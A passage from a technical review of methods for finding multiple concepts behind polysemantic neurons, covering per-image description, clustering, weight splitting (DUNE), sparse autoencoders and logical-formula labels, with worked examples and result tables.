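A program can also describe the images one at a time and group the descriptions afterwards. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this in *CoE*, with a method called Chain-of-Explanation. GPT-4o receives 15 image patches for each channel and writes three short concepts for each patch. Its instructions list 13 kinds of property to consider, including objects, colours, textures and positions. The program pools the concepts and uses a smaller language model to merge those that mean the same thing.

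Each patch gets its own description, so an uncommon trigger can be described even when most patches show something else. For one channel, GPT-4o listed "shark" for nine of the 15 patches and "keypad" for two. Describe-and-Dissect, which summarises the captions, would probably have left out the keypads.

Once the concepts are pooled, the list no longer shows which of them came from the same image. In this channel, every patch described as "shark" was also described as "blue", and nearly all of them as "water", so what may be one trigger is counted as three concepts. The final list has 14 concepts, although sharks and keypads account for 11 of the 15 patches. Yu and colleagues report an average of 13 concepts per channel in the image classifier ResNet-152, but that doesn't mean the average channel has 13 unrelated triggers, because a channel whose 15 patches all received the same three words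 would count as having three concepts.

Yu and colleagues summarise the variety of concepts with a normalised entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log P

pᵢ is the share of concept i, and P is the number of different concepts. When P is below 15, the researchers add filler concepts that each count once. H reaches its maximum of 1 when every concept is equally common.

A channel whose 15 patches all received the same three concepts would score 0.70. If eight patches showed boats and seven showed lamps, and each object consistently received its own three concepts, the score would be 0.85. The score rises when a second trigger appears, but also when GPT-4o uses varied vocabulary for a single trigger. If all 45 concepts were different, the channel would score 1 even if every patch showed the same shape.

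People compared 300 pairs of channels and judged which channel in each pair was more polysemantic. Their judgments agreed with the entropy score 75 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing, so the score captures some of what people recognise as polysemanticity.

Chain-of-Explanation explains the network's decision about an image by selecting, from each important channel's list, the concept that best fits a caption of the image. This step raised the average quality of explanations from 3.25 to 5.06 out of 6 when rated by GPT-4o, and from 3.34 to 5.04 when rated by people. The gain shows that a list can be more useful than a single fixed label. It is weaker evidence that the selected concept is what activated the channel, because a word chosen to fit the image would tend to look accurate even if the channel had responded to something else.

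### Five descriptions per neuron in language models

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) applies clustering to language models, using text excerpts instead of images. PRISM samples 1,000 excerpts at regular intervals across the top 1 percent of a neuron's activations, rather than taking only the highest. It converts the excerpts into vectors and divides them into five clusters with k-means. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes each cluster from its 20 most strongly activating excerpts.

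The researchers scored each description with CoSy's AUC test, using ten generated passages and 1,000 control passages in place of images. For 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI language model, PRISM's best description had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for an earlier method that writes one description per neuron.

Choosing the best of five descriptions gives PRISM an advantage over a method with only one attempt. The average across all five was 0.65, almost the same as the earlier method's score, so the other four averaged only 0.60. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model from Meta, the best description averaged 0.71 and all five averaged 0.52, so the other four averaged about 0.47, slightly below chance. At least some of these neurons probably have fewer than five triggers that the method can describe well, and the extra clusters produce descriptions that don't predict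 the neurons' activations.

This affects PRISM's measure of polysemanticity, which is the average similarity between the five descriptions. A low value indicates a polysemantic neuron, but five poor descriptions of unrelated subjects would also produce one. Kopf and colleagues report that the measure agreed strongly with human ratings in a study of seven people and eight examples. Those people rated how coherent the cluster labels were, which doesn't show whether each label names a real trigger. Counting only descriptions whose own AUC exceeds a chosen level would give a better estimate of how many triggers the method has found.

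Using more clusters improved the best description but lowered the average, because the algorithm began to split coherent patterns. The researchers acknowledge that with a fixed number of clusters, PRISM may miss some of a neuron's concepts, including the most important ones.

PRISM's sampling could be more useful for image models than its choice of five clusters. When Kopf and colleagues sampled from the top 25 percent of activations instead of the top 1 percent, the descriptions scored about as well. If the same holds for images, a labelling program could sample much lower-ranked activations, where weaker triggers are more likely to appear, without making its labels less accurate.

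## Splitting a neuron by the earlier units that drive it

Some methods group the images that activate a neuron by which units in the preceding layer raised its activation. They don't group by appearance because two images can look nothing alike and still activate a neuron for the same reason. These methods assume that unrelated concepts activate a neuron through different units. For example, a boat might activate it through units for hulls and water, and a lamp through a unit for lampshades.

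Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, apply this idea to the 100 images that activate a neuron most. For each image, PURE gives every unit i in the preceding layer a score:

Rᵢ = aᵢ · ∂A/∂aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the unit's activation, and the derivative measures how much the neuron's activation A changes when aᵢ does. The k-means algorithm then divides the 100 lists of scores into groups, usually two, and PURE treats each group as a separate "virtual" neuron.

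The scores leave out parts of an image that don't affect the neuron. One neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon, but some of its top images also contain airplanes or boats. These objects activate other neurons in the layer, so O'Mahony and colleagues' method can place two horizon images far apart. On three ResNet classifiers, PURE's groups were more distinct, as measured by CLIP, than groups based on the layer's activations. PURE separated printed letters from orcas in one neuron and, in another, badgers from the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs.

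PURE sorts images without changing the network, so a researcher can't run feature visualization on one virtual neuron. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) builds real channels instead. The researchers copied a ResNet-50 channel that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers, then removed from each copy the weights used mainly for the other class. Across all the channels they split, each new channel's activation was higher than the original's on its own class and slightly negative on the other. The procedure needs class labels and handles two classes at a time.

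### Dividing the weights

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, remove both restrictions. DUNE replaces a neuron with several subunits, each of which has its own share of the neuron's incoming weights. It works on layers where the neuron's pre-activation, its value before any nonlinear function, is a weighted sum:

z = Σ wᵢaᵢ + b

Unit i contributes cᵢ = wᵢaᵢ, its weight times its activation. For a plain weighted sum, PURE's score reduces to this product.

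The main test uses the last layer of DINOv2-B, a vision transformer. The neurons are the 768 outputs of that layer's feed-forward block, and each has 3,072 incoming weights. Researchers who label neurons usually examine the block's hidden entries instead. Bağcı and colleagues sample two tokens from each ImageNet training image, about 2.56 million in all. For each neuron, DUNE keeps the 400,000 tokens with the highest activations and calculates their contribution vectors.

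DUNE then groups these vectors with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions without a preset number of clusters. Each cluster must contain at least 1,000 tokens, and vectors outside the dense regions belong to no cluster. If HDBSCAN finds only one cluster, DUNE does not split the neuron.

Otherwise, DUNE compares each preceding unit's average contribution across the clusters. A weight that matters mainly to one cluster goes to that cluster's subunit, and a weight that matters to several clusters can be shared by their subunits. A setting called ρ controls how exclusive the assignment is. DUNE tries 20 values of ρ for each neuron and chooses the one for which each subunit most exceeds the others on its own cluster's tokens.

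A neuron with four incoming weights and no bias might respond to both boats and lamps. One of the earlier units feeding into it might detect bright highlights, which appear in images of both.

| Preceding unit | Original weight | Contribution for a boat | Contribution for a lamp | Weight in boat subunit | Weight in lamp subunit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hulls | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| water | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
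| lampshades | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| highlights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 4 | 3 | | |

In this example, the two subunits share the highlights weight equally. On the boat image, the boat subunit outputs 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 and the lamp subunit outputs 0.5, which add up to the original 4. On the lamp image, they output 0.5 and 2.5, which add up to 3. On an image with both objects and the same highlights, they would output 3.5 and 2.5, and the original neuron would output 6.

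The sums match because each original weight equals the sum of its shares. If wᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the share in subunit k, then:

Σₖ Σᵢ wᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾aᵢ = Σᵢ aᵢ Σₖ wᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ

Adding up the subunits, then adding the bias once, gives z. The subunits have to be added before any nonlinear function is applied. For example, subunits of 3 and −1 add up to 2, but a function that sets negative values to zero would turn them into 3 and 0, which add up to 3.

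This equality holds for every image, including images that DUNE never clustered. It would also hold if the weights were divided at random, so it is not evidence that the subunits correspond to real triggers.

### The comparison with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders offer a different way around polysemantic neurons, which is to stop labelling neurons and label learned features instead. An encoder turns a layer's activation vector h into a longer list of features f, most of them zero, and a decoder tries to rebuild the vector:

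ĥ = Df + b

Training reduces the error ‖h − ĥ‖² while keeping f sparse. Each column of D is a direction across the whole layer, so one feature can represent boats even if no single neuron does. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) presents these features as better suited than raw neurons to interpreting and controlling models that combine images and text.

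The features don't directly describe a given neuron, which is one of Hesse and colleagues' objections. A researcher could find several candidate triggers by listing the features with large entries in the neuron's row of D. But that list would describe the reconstruction ĥ, which may omit part of the neuron's real activation.

Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with seven kinds of sparse autoencoder and several other methods, most of which produce eight times as many units as the layer has neurons. Coherence measures how similar a unit's 100 top-activating images are in the network's own representation. For the simulation correlation, the researchers choose one concept for each unit and test it on new images. R² is the share of the variation in the original activations that a method reproduces, and accuracy is ImageNet classification accuracy with the reproduced activations.

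| Units | Coherence | Simulation correlation | Accuracy | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 0.10 | 84.3% | 100% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 0.32 | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 0.33 | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 0.08 | 84.3% | 99.97% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 0.34 | 84.3% | 100% |

The autoencoders with the most interpretable features lost some accuracy, and the one that lost almost none had features less coherent than the original neurons. DUNE avoided this trade-off, but its margin over the Archetypal autoencoder in simulation is small, and a correlation of 0.34 leaves most of a subunit's behaviour unpredicted.

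In a third test, three vision-language models compared grids of nine top-activating images and chose the more coherent one. DUNE's subunits won 67 percent of their comparisons and the original neurons 43 percent. A matrix factorisation method won 78 percent, but its R² was only 57 percent.

Random subunits are the most useful comparison for judging the idea. When Bağcı and colleagues divided each neuron's weights at random into about as many parts as DUNE produces, coherence was 35.7 and the simulation correlation was 0.13, both close to the original neurons' scores. DUNE's gains therefore come mainly from how it groups contributions, not from having more units.

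DUNE's gains varied across networks. On a vision transformer trained with class labels, it ranked first with the three judges and roughly doubled coherence. On ConvNeXtV2, the only convolutional network in the comparison, it raised coherence from 9.9 to 32.7, but the simulation correlation stayed at about 0.18. The Matching Pursuit autoencoder reached 0.33. In that network, the top images for each DUNE subunit were more alike than those for the original neurons, but a single concept predicted the subunits' activations over all images no better than it predicted the original neurons' activations.

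DUNE's subunits were 92 percent similar across repeated runs on the same data, compared with 87 percent for the most stable autoencoder and 13 percent for the simplest. This matters because a neuron's labels shouldn't depend on the run. The comparison somewhat favours DUNE, since it has no random starting point to vary. DUNE is also slow, taking 26 to 30 hours per layer on one processor, although a researcher needs to do this only once.

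### Removing an object from a caption

Bağcı and colleagues also tested whether changing the subunits changes a model's output in a targeted way. They asked LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images, questions such as "Is there a cake in the image?" and calculated how much each subunit favoured "yes" over "no". They then suppressed the subunits that favoured "yes" most and had the model write a caption. Ideally, the caption would omit that object and keep the others. The test covered 2,955 image-object pairs.

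Setting the chosen DUNE subunits to zero removed the object in 54 percent of cases and kept 67 percent of the other objects. At a similar removal rate, the best autoencoder kept 60 percent and the original neurons 41 percent. Part of the autoencoders' loss came from reconstruction. With no feature suppressed, the Archetypal autoencoder's captions were already missing about 20 percent of the other objects, compared with 3 percent for DUNE.

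Since whole neurons did worse than subunits, the subunits probably perform separate functions that the neurons combine. But the test selects subunits from across the layer and scores the caption, so it doesn't show that any particular neuron was split into its real triggers. The model can also replace a removed object with a similar one. When the researchers suppressed the subunits for "train", it described the same maroon and yellow vehicle as a tractor.

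### How many subunits, and what to call them

The illustrated neurons in DINOv2-B have between one and eight subunits. The average in the main test is eight, but Bağcı and colleagues chose the settings to match the size of the autoencoders. With only 60,000 tokens per neuron, the same layer averages four. With 400,000 tokens and a minimum cluster size of 750 instead of 1,000, it averages 11.4. HDBSCAN sets the number of subunits for each neuron, but these settings largely determine how many it finds, so a neuron with eight subunits doesn't necessarily have eight unrelated triggers.

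The simulation correlation doesn't show where to stop splitting either. It rose from 0.29 at four subunits per neuron to 0.34 at eight and 0.36 at 11.4. Finer groups are easier to predict with one concept, even if several of them are varieties of the same trigger.

DUNE also doesn't name its subunits, and people wrote the labels in the illustrations. Any one-label method could supply these labels, since those methods work well on units with one trigger. The simulation test already selects a concept for each subunit, but it averages the scores and doesn't check whether a neuron's subunits received different concepts. Merging subunits with similar labels, then testing whether each remaining labelled concept activates the neuron, would let DUNE find several labels per neuron.

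An experiment on language models gives some idea of what splitting a neuron can reveal. An automated labeller described one neuron in Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, as "mathematical limits and infinity". The label scored 0.93 on a test of how well it predicted the neuron's activity on new passages, although the neuron also responded to a passage about a restaurant's cornbread. DUNE divided this neuron into 24 subunits. The labeller described six of them, and its labels included sports statistics, copyright notices and sounds of distress, none of which the original label mentioned. For another neuron, three of the eight labels concerned scripts, HTML code and web fonts, which might reasonably count as one trigger.

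DUNE is more likely to find a weak trigger than methods that examine 100 images are. The 400,000 tokens are about 16 percent of the sample, so if a neuron's activations follow a bell curve, the cut-off is only one standard deviation above the mean. In the earlier example of 5,000 boats and 5,000 lamps among 100,000 images, the top 16 percent would include nearly all the lamps.

DUNE still misses triggers below the cut-off, as well as rare or small ones. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images, which supply 2,600 of the sampled tokens. If a trigger appears in only one class and fills a tenth of each picture, about 260 of them will show it, well short of the 1,000 that a cluster needs. Because the subunits still add up to the original neuron, the trigger's contribution passes through subunits that DUNE formed for other triggers. A label for the main trigger of such a subunit would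 leave it out again.

### When routes don't match concepts

The assumption behind these methods can fail when one concept reaches a neuron by several routes. Grouping by contributions would probably split the dog-head neuron that Olah and colleagues traced into left-facing and right-facing subunits, although "dog head" would be the right label for both.

PURE made a related error on two ResNet-50 neurons. Images from a single class, lacewings for one neuron and buckeyes for the other, had such similar scores that they formed their own cluster, and the grouping no longer matched the visible concepts. Dreyer and colleagues do not estimate how common such cases are.

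Two concepts can also activate a neuron through the same earlier units. Another neuron in the same network responds to toy windmills and dogs' ears, apparently because both contain triangular shapes. CLIP separated the dogs from the windmills, but PURE's scores were similar for both. Grouping images by the earlier units that drive the neuron seems to give the better answer here, as it would for the neuron that responds to elliptical shapes.

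A shared route is a more serious problem when the preceding unit is itself polysemantic. If a single earlier unit responded to both hulls and lampshades and supplied most of the neuron's activation, boats and lamps would produce nearly the same contribution vector despite having nothing relevant in common. Neither PURE nor DUNE could use those vectors to separate them. Looking further back might help. Dreyer and colleagues suggest clustering whole circuits, the chains of units that lead to a neuron, instead of one preceding layer.

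The existing experiments can't show how often unrelated triggers share a route. Hesse and colleagues count a channel as polysemantic only if its average contributions for two classes have a cosine similarity below 0.5, which excludes these cases by definition. Even their clock-and-cauliflower channel scores 0.47, just under the limit. They also expect the method to work better in later layers, where units represent more meaningful concepts. Their DINOv2-B tests cover only the last three of 12 layers. Overlapping routes are probably more common in earlier layers, where units detect edges and textures that many objects share.

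## Describing a neuron with logical combinations of concepts

A program can write a label that combines several concepts, such as "boat OR lamp", without splitting the neuron or its images. It tries many such formulas and keeps the one that best matches the places where the neuron is active. The label can then include a second concept that activates the neuron, but it may also include a concept only because adding words tends to improve the match.

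### Measuring overlap with a concept

The score behind most of these methods comes from Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. It needs a probing dataset in which people have marked where each concept appears in each image. One such dataset, Broden, has 1,198 concepts, including objects, scenes and colours. The program enlarges the neuron's activation map to the size of the image and marks the positions whose activations are in the neuron's top 0.5 percent across the whole dataset. It then calculates the intersection over union (IoU) for each concept L:

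IoU(L) = Σ |M(x) ∩ S(x, L)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ S(x, L)|

M(x) is the set of positions in image x where the neuron is strongly active, S(x, L) is the set of positions that people marked as L, and the sums run over all images. The score is 1 if the two sets always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Network Dissection labels the neuron with the single concept that has the highest score.

Because the score uses positions, it can separate objects that often appear together. If a neuron is active on a lamp but not on the table under it, its activity overlaps with "lamp" but not with "table". A method that reduces the neuron's activity on each image to one number would need pictures of lamps without tables to tell the two objects apart.

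### Building a formula

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas replace a neuron's single-concept label with a formula that joins concepts with AND, OR and AND NOT. Suppose a neuron is strongly active at six positions in a picture of a boat and four in a picture of a lamp. The boat covers five of the six active positions and three inactive ones. The lamp covers three of the four active positions and one inactive one.

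| Formula | Active positions covered | Other positions covered | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| boat | 5 | 3 | 5/13 = 0.38 |
| lamp | 3 | 1 | 3/11 = 0.27 |
| boat OR lamp | 8 | 4 | 8/14 = 0.57 |

The denominator is the ten active positions plus any inactive positions the formula covers. Adding "OR lamp" raises the score because it adds three active positions and only one inactive position. AND can also raise the score by narrowing a concept. If the boat is white only where the neuron is active, "boat AND white" covers the same five active positions and no others, so it scores 5/10, or 0.5.

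With 1,198 concepts and three connectives, there are about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts, so Mu and Andreas use beam search. The program scores each concept on its own and keeps the best ones, usually five. It then extends each of these with every other concept and connective, keeps the five best results, and repeats until the formulas reach the maximum length, usually three concepts. On Broden, the program scores about 54,000 formulas per neuron.

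For the boat-and-lamp neuron, the search would probably keep both words in the first round and join them in the second. This is an advantage over CLIP-Dissect, whose top words may all be synonyms of "boat". In this search, adding a synonym that covers the same positions as "boat" does not raise the score.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, compared single concepts with three-concept formulas on the last layer of ResNet-18. The average IoU rose from 0.05 with single concepts to 0.08 with formulas. They also report that Mu and Andreas judged 31 percent of neurons polysemantic based on the neurons' formulas.

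### Why a longer formula is weak evidence

A formula's score can rise even if the added concept isn't a trigger. Let s be the current IoU, and suppose that a new concept covers i active positions and e others, none of which the formula already covers. Joining it with OR raises the score whenever:

i / e > s

At the single-concept average of 0.05, the neuron only has to be strongly active on about 5 percent of the area the new concept covers. That is ten times its average rate of 0.5 percent across all positions, but a concept that often appears next to a real trigger could reach 5 percent, and the program has more than a thousand concepts to try.

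Such accidents are more likely because the activation map in a late layer is much coarser than the image. When the program enlarges the map, active regions can extend over neighbouring objects. Suppose a cushion beside the lamp covers the one remaining active position and one inactive position. "Boat OR lamp OR cushion" then scores 9/15, or 0.60, which is higher than the correct formula's 0.57.

Similar concepts can also fill the available places in a formula. In many datasets, each position has only one object label, so people mark a ship as "ship", not "boat". Adding "ship" to "boat" therefore makes the formula cover every ship on which the neuron is active, and if ships outnumber lamps, "ship" may take the place that "lamp" needs. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) gives the formula "bed OR ball pit OR pillow" for one neuron. The formula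 names three concepts, but the neuron probably has only two triggers, because pillows usually lie on beds.

La Rosa and colleagues warn that lengthening a formula can artificially raise its IoU, and they recommend reporting other measures alongside it. One is activation coverage, the share of strongly active positions that the formula covers. It rose only from 14 percent for single concepts to 15 percent for three-concept formulas, even though most of the longer formulas used OR. Network Dissection often chose scene labels that cover the whole image, such as "street", and the longer formulas mostly replaced these with smaller concepts that fitted better.

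They also hid everything in each image except the labelled regions and compared the neuron's activations before and after. The similarity was 0.62 for single concepts and 0.57 for formulas, where 1 means the same pattern of activation. The difference is small compared with the variation between neurons, and scene labels have an advantage because they leave the whole image visible. Still, the test provides no evidence that the formulas capture more of what drives the neurons.

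There is better evidence that formulas can identify concepts that affect the network's behavior. Mu and Andreas used them to make "copy-paste" images, in which pasting in an object predictably changes the model's output. This kind of test can confirm a concept in the formula, but it can't find concepts that activate the neuron and are missing from the formula.

### Separate formulas for weaker activations

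Network Dissection and the original formulas describe only the top 0.5 percent of positions by activation. If a trigger's activations fall below that cut-off, naming it cannot improve a formula's score. La Rosa and colleagues address this with Clustered Compositional Explanations, which uses k-means to divide a neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges. It then finds a three-concept formula for each range, counting only the positions whose activations fall within it.

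If boats activate a neuron at about 4 and lamps at about 3, "lamp" may outscore "boat" in a lower activation range. La Rosa and colleagues chose five ranges because using more mostly produced the same labels. In preliminary experiments, they also found that the network uses several activation ranges to make decisions, which suggests that the weaker responses matter.

Five beam searches per neuron would be slow, since one took more than an hour. To speed up the search, the program first estimates the highest score each formula could have from the size and outline of its concepts. It calculates the exact score only if this estimate is high enough to rank among the best found so far. This reduced the exact calculations from about 40,000 per neuron to 129 and the time to under two minutes, without changing the result.

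The formulas for the lower ranges were often meaningless. In the lowest range, most were lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few lists recurred across neurons. On untrained networks, the method produced labels like these in every range. The researchers therefore treat such labels as defaults that the search returns when activations are unrelated to any concept, and they call the ranges that receive them unspecialised.

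| Activation range in ResNet-18 | Unspecialised | Average IoU | Activation coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 93% | 0.27 | 54% |
| 2 | 37% | 0.15 | 49% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.12 | 33% |
| 4 | 0% | 0.10 | 25% |
| 5 (highest) | 0% | 0.09 | 22% |

The least informative labels have the highest IoU scores because weak activations and common colours each fill much of an image, so they overlap a great deal by chance. A high IoU in a low activation range is therefore not evidence that the concept triggers the neuron, and a researcher could compare each formula with those from an untrained network before trusting it. Whether a range gets uninformative labels depends on how close its activations are to zero. In a DenseNet-161 layer that also allows negative activations, the middle range contained the values near zero, and 95 percent of its labels were defaults.

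Above the unspecialised ranges, labels usually become more specific as activations rise. For example, one neuron responds to streets in increasingly specific settings. Lower activations tend to surround the object that produces the highest ones, so the label "water" in a middle range may reflect the edge of the response to a boat rather than a second trigger.

Other neurons do have unrelated labels in different activation ranges, such as one that responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons and judged about 85 percent polysemantic, counting a neuron as monosemantic only if the labels for all its ranges were related. This is far above the 31 percent that Mu and Andreas found using only the highest activations, and it supports the suspicion that labels based on top activations miss some of the concepts that activate a neuron. But five formulas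 can contain up to 15 concepts instead of three, which gives accidental and neighbouring concepts more chances to make a neuron look polysemantic. La Rosa and colleagues call the judgment subjective and offer the figure only as an indication.

### Combining class labels by AUC

INVERT, which Bykov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses class labels and doesn't need the positions of concepts marked in each image. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as searching for the logical combination of class labels with the highest AUC. The labels can be narrow, such as a breed of dog, or cover broader groups of classes. The method suits datasets like ImageNet, in which every image already has a class, but it can't name a colour, texture or background object that has no class label.

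AUC rewards adding a second trigger less than IoU does. In the earlier dataset of 1,000 images, "boat" and "boat OR lamp" both have a perfect AUC of 1 if each formula's comparison images are all those that don't fit it, so adding lamps doesn't improve the score.

Letting the activations vary changes this only slightly. If they follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and average 4 for boats, 3 for lamps and 0 for everything else, "boat" scores 0.985 and "boat OR lamp" scores 0.990. If lamps averaged 1 instead of 3, adding them would lower the score from 0.997 to 0.879. An AUC search is therefore likely to include a second concept only if that concept activates the neuron nearly as strongly as the first.

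Oikarinen and colleagues compared methods that describe neurons with logical formulas, again using SigLIP to measure simulation correlation. On a late layer of ResNet-50, Network Dissection scored 0.124, three-concept formulas scored 0.140, and the clustered version, with up to 15 concepts, scored 0.151. Using a combination of classes instead of one raised INVERT's correlation from 0.187 to 0.234, but lowered it from 0.134 to 0.110 on a vision transformer. Weighted sums of concepts had the highest correlations on both networks.

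The small improvement from one concept to 15 suggests that most of the extra concepts did little to predict the neurons' behaviour. However, the comparison disadvantages the methods based on Broden. Oikarinen and colleagues note that Broden lacks concepts such as animal species, which neurons in the late layers of ImageNet classifiers often respond to. The vision transformer's neurons also had only one activation per image, so the researchers had to assign the same value to every position, which removes the main advantage of overlap scores.

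### What beam search misses

Beam search can discard a concept that would have been useful in a later combination. For example, "table" and "dining room" may each cover so many positions where the neuron is inactive that neither ranks among the five best single concepts. The search then never tries "table AND dining room", even if that combination matches the neuron well.

To find out how often this happens, La Rosa and Gilpin developed an algorithm that always finds the formula with the highest IoU. It divides image positions into unique ones, which have a single concept label, and common ones, which have several. For a formula L, the IoU becomes:

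IoU(L) = (Iᵤ + I꜀) / (N + Eᵤ + E꜀)

N is the number of active positions. Iᵤ and I꜀ are the active unique and common positions that the formula covers, and Eᵤ and E꜀ are the inactive unique and common positions it covers. Two concepts can't share a unique position, so the program can calculate the unique terms exactly without comparing masks. OR adds the unique counts of the formula's two sides, AND reduces the count to zero, and AND NOT keeps the left side's count.

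It estimates the minimum and maximum number of common positions that a combination of concepts can cover. Suppose an image has 60 active common positions, of which "table" covers 30 and "dining room" covers 40. The combination "table OR dining room" covers at least 40 positions, if one concept lies inside the other, and at most 60. The combination "table AND dining room" covers at least 10, because 30 and 40 add up to 10 more than 60, and at most 30.

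The algorithm uses these limits to calculate a minimum and a maximum score for each partial formula and all its possible extensions. It always works next on the partial formula with the highest maximum. If one partial formula has a minimum of 0.06 and another has a maximum of 0.05, the algorithm discards the second and all its extensions. It never underestimates a maximum, so it can't discard the best formula.

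On Broden, the algorithm took about 96 minutes per ResNet-18 neuron, slightly less than ordinary beam search. It estimated scores for more than 100 million partial formulas but calculated the exact score of only 47 on average. A beam search guided by similar estimates took about two minutes, so it remains the practical choice for labelling many neurons.

For 9 percent of neurons in ResNet-18, 23 percent in AlexNet and 39 percent in DenseNet-161, beam search found a different formula from the optimal one. In some of these cases, the two formulas had equal scores and differed only in how they connected the same concepts. Excluding those cases, beam search returned a lower-scoring formula for about 7, 23 and 28 percent of neurons, respectively. The optimal formula's improvement was mostly small. Where the formulas differed, the average IoU was 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the optimal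 formula in ResNet-18, and 0.039 and 0.041 in DenseNet-161. Researchers usually consider a neuron uninterpretable if its IoU is below 0.04, so many of the DenseNet-161 differences concern neurons that no formula describes well.

The differences in content can be larger than the scores suggest.

| Neuron | Beam search | IoU | Optimal formula | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 30 | balcony interior OR indoor control tower OR dinette | 0.088 | (table AND dining room) OR balcony interior | 0.100 |
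| ResNet-18, 39 | (bed AND NOT black) OR pillow | 0.044 | pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool | 0.047 |
| ResNet-18, 56 | (table AND dining room) OR lamp | 0.045 | (table OR chair) AND dining room | 0.051 |
| AlexNet, 21 | (road AND street) AND NOT white | 0.028 | (waiting room OR home poolroom) AND floor | 0.031 |

Neuron 39 is the clearest sign that beam search can settle on one trigger. The search found beds and pillows, which are related, but missed pool tables and swimming pools. Adding one concept at a time, it could have reached the optimal formula only if "pillow OR pool table", or another pair from that formula, had ranked among the five best candidates. Variations on beds and pillows may have taken those places.

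The opposite error occurs with neuron 56. The beam-search formula includes lamps, which would suggest a second trigger, while the optimal formula describes only dining-room furniture. The optimal formula's higher score doesn't prove that lamps are irrelevant, because the formula has room for only three concepts and "chair" may have been more useful. The two formulas for the AlexNet neuron have no concept in common but score almost the same. Both could be partly right, or the neuron could respond to flat ground in general.

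La Rosa and Gilpin's analysis doesn't separate missed triggers from missed details, so it can't show how often beam search overlooks a real second trigger. They report that when the concepts differed, the better formulas often used AND or AND NOT. This suggests that beam search more often describes one trigger imprecisely than misses another. Beam search also can't revise an earlier choice. One of its formulas, "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", implies that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset contains no such images, and the optimal formula has the same score but excludes only flowers in dining rooms.

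Finding the best-scoring formula doesn't guarantee a complete description either. Which formula scores best depends on the maximum length and on the rule that formulas grow by one concept at a time. For example, "(boat AND water) OR (lamp AND bedroom)" is a natural way to describe two triggers, but it breaks this rule because it joins two finished pairs. La Rosa and Gilpin think capturing such neurons would probably require both longer formulas and a looser rule. They also suggest returning several formulas with similar scores. For neuron 39, such a list would probably have included both the beds and the swimming pools.

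### Masks without human annotators

All the overlap methods depend on which concepts people have marked in the images. If nobody outlined the lamps, no formula can include lamps. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) removes the need for human annotation by using CAT-Seg, a model that segments images according to any list of words. The user writes one or more lists, for example of objects, parts and colours. For each list, CAT-Seg assigns every pixel the word that fits it best. The program then divides the neuron's activations into five ranges and searches for formulas as before.

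One test compared formulas based on masks generated by CAT-Seg with formulas based on human masks, using 512 neurons of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes and images that people had already annotated. In the highest activation range, the CAT-Seg formulas had an average IoU of 0.079, compared with 0.070 for the human-mask formulas, and covered 21 percent of the active positions, compared with 18 percent. In the lowest range, the human-mask formulas scored slightly higher, 0.219 to 0.212. Generated masks therefore seem good enough to replace human ones on ordinary scenes. The higher scores don't show that the labels are more accurate, because each set of formulas was scored against its own masks.

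For polysemantic neurons, the main benefit is that a researcher can add concepts after seeing the first results. If the top-activating images show lamps but the formula doesn't include them, the researcher can add "lamp" to the object list, and the program redraws only the masks for that list. Every pixel gets the best-fitting word on the list, so if "lamp" were missing, lamps would get another name. An object that activates the neuron could then appear in the formula under the wrong label.

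## Removing a found concept and searching again

After labelling a neuron "boat", a program can remove that concept and search again for another, such as "lamp". It could forbid the word "boat", drop the images that show boats, subtract the activation that boats explain, or remove the boat direction from a vector that represents the neuron. If it forbids only the word, it will probably find a near-synonym such as "ship" next.

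### Four ways to discard a concept

The invented neuron from earlier has an activation of 4 for boats and 3 for lamps. Suppose a program scores each word by the average activation of the images it fits, and that "ship" fits the same images as "boat".

Removing a direction requires a vector for the neuron in a space that also contains text, such as CLIP's. Suppose this vector is 4 × boat + 3 × lamp, where the boat and lamp directions have length one and are perpendicular. Each word's score is the dot product of its direction with this vector. If the ship direction has a dot product of 0.9 with the boat direction and 0 with the lamp direction, "ship" starts with a score of 4 × 0.9 = 3.6.

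| What the program discards | Score of "ship" afterwards | Score of "lamp" afterwards | Next label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "boat" | 4 | 3 | ship |
| All images of boats | none (no images left) | 3 | lamp |
| The activation that "boat" predicts | 0 | 3 | lamp |
| The boat direction | 0 | 3 | lamp |

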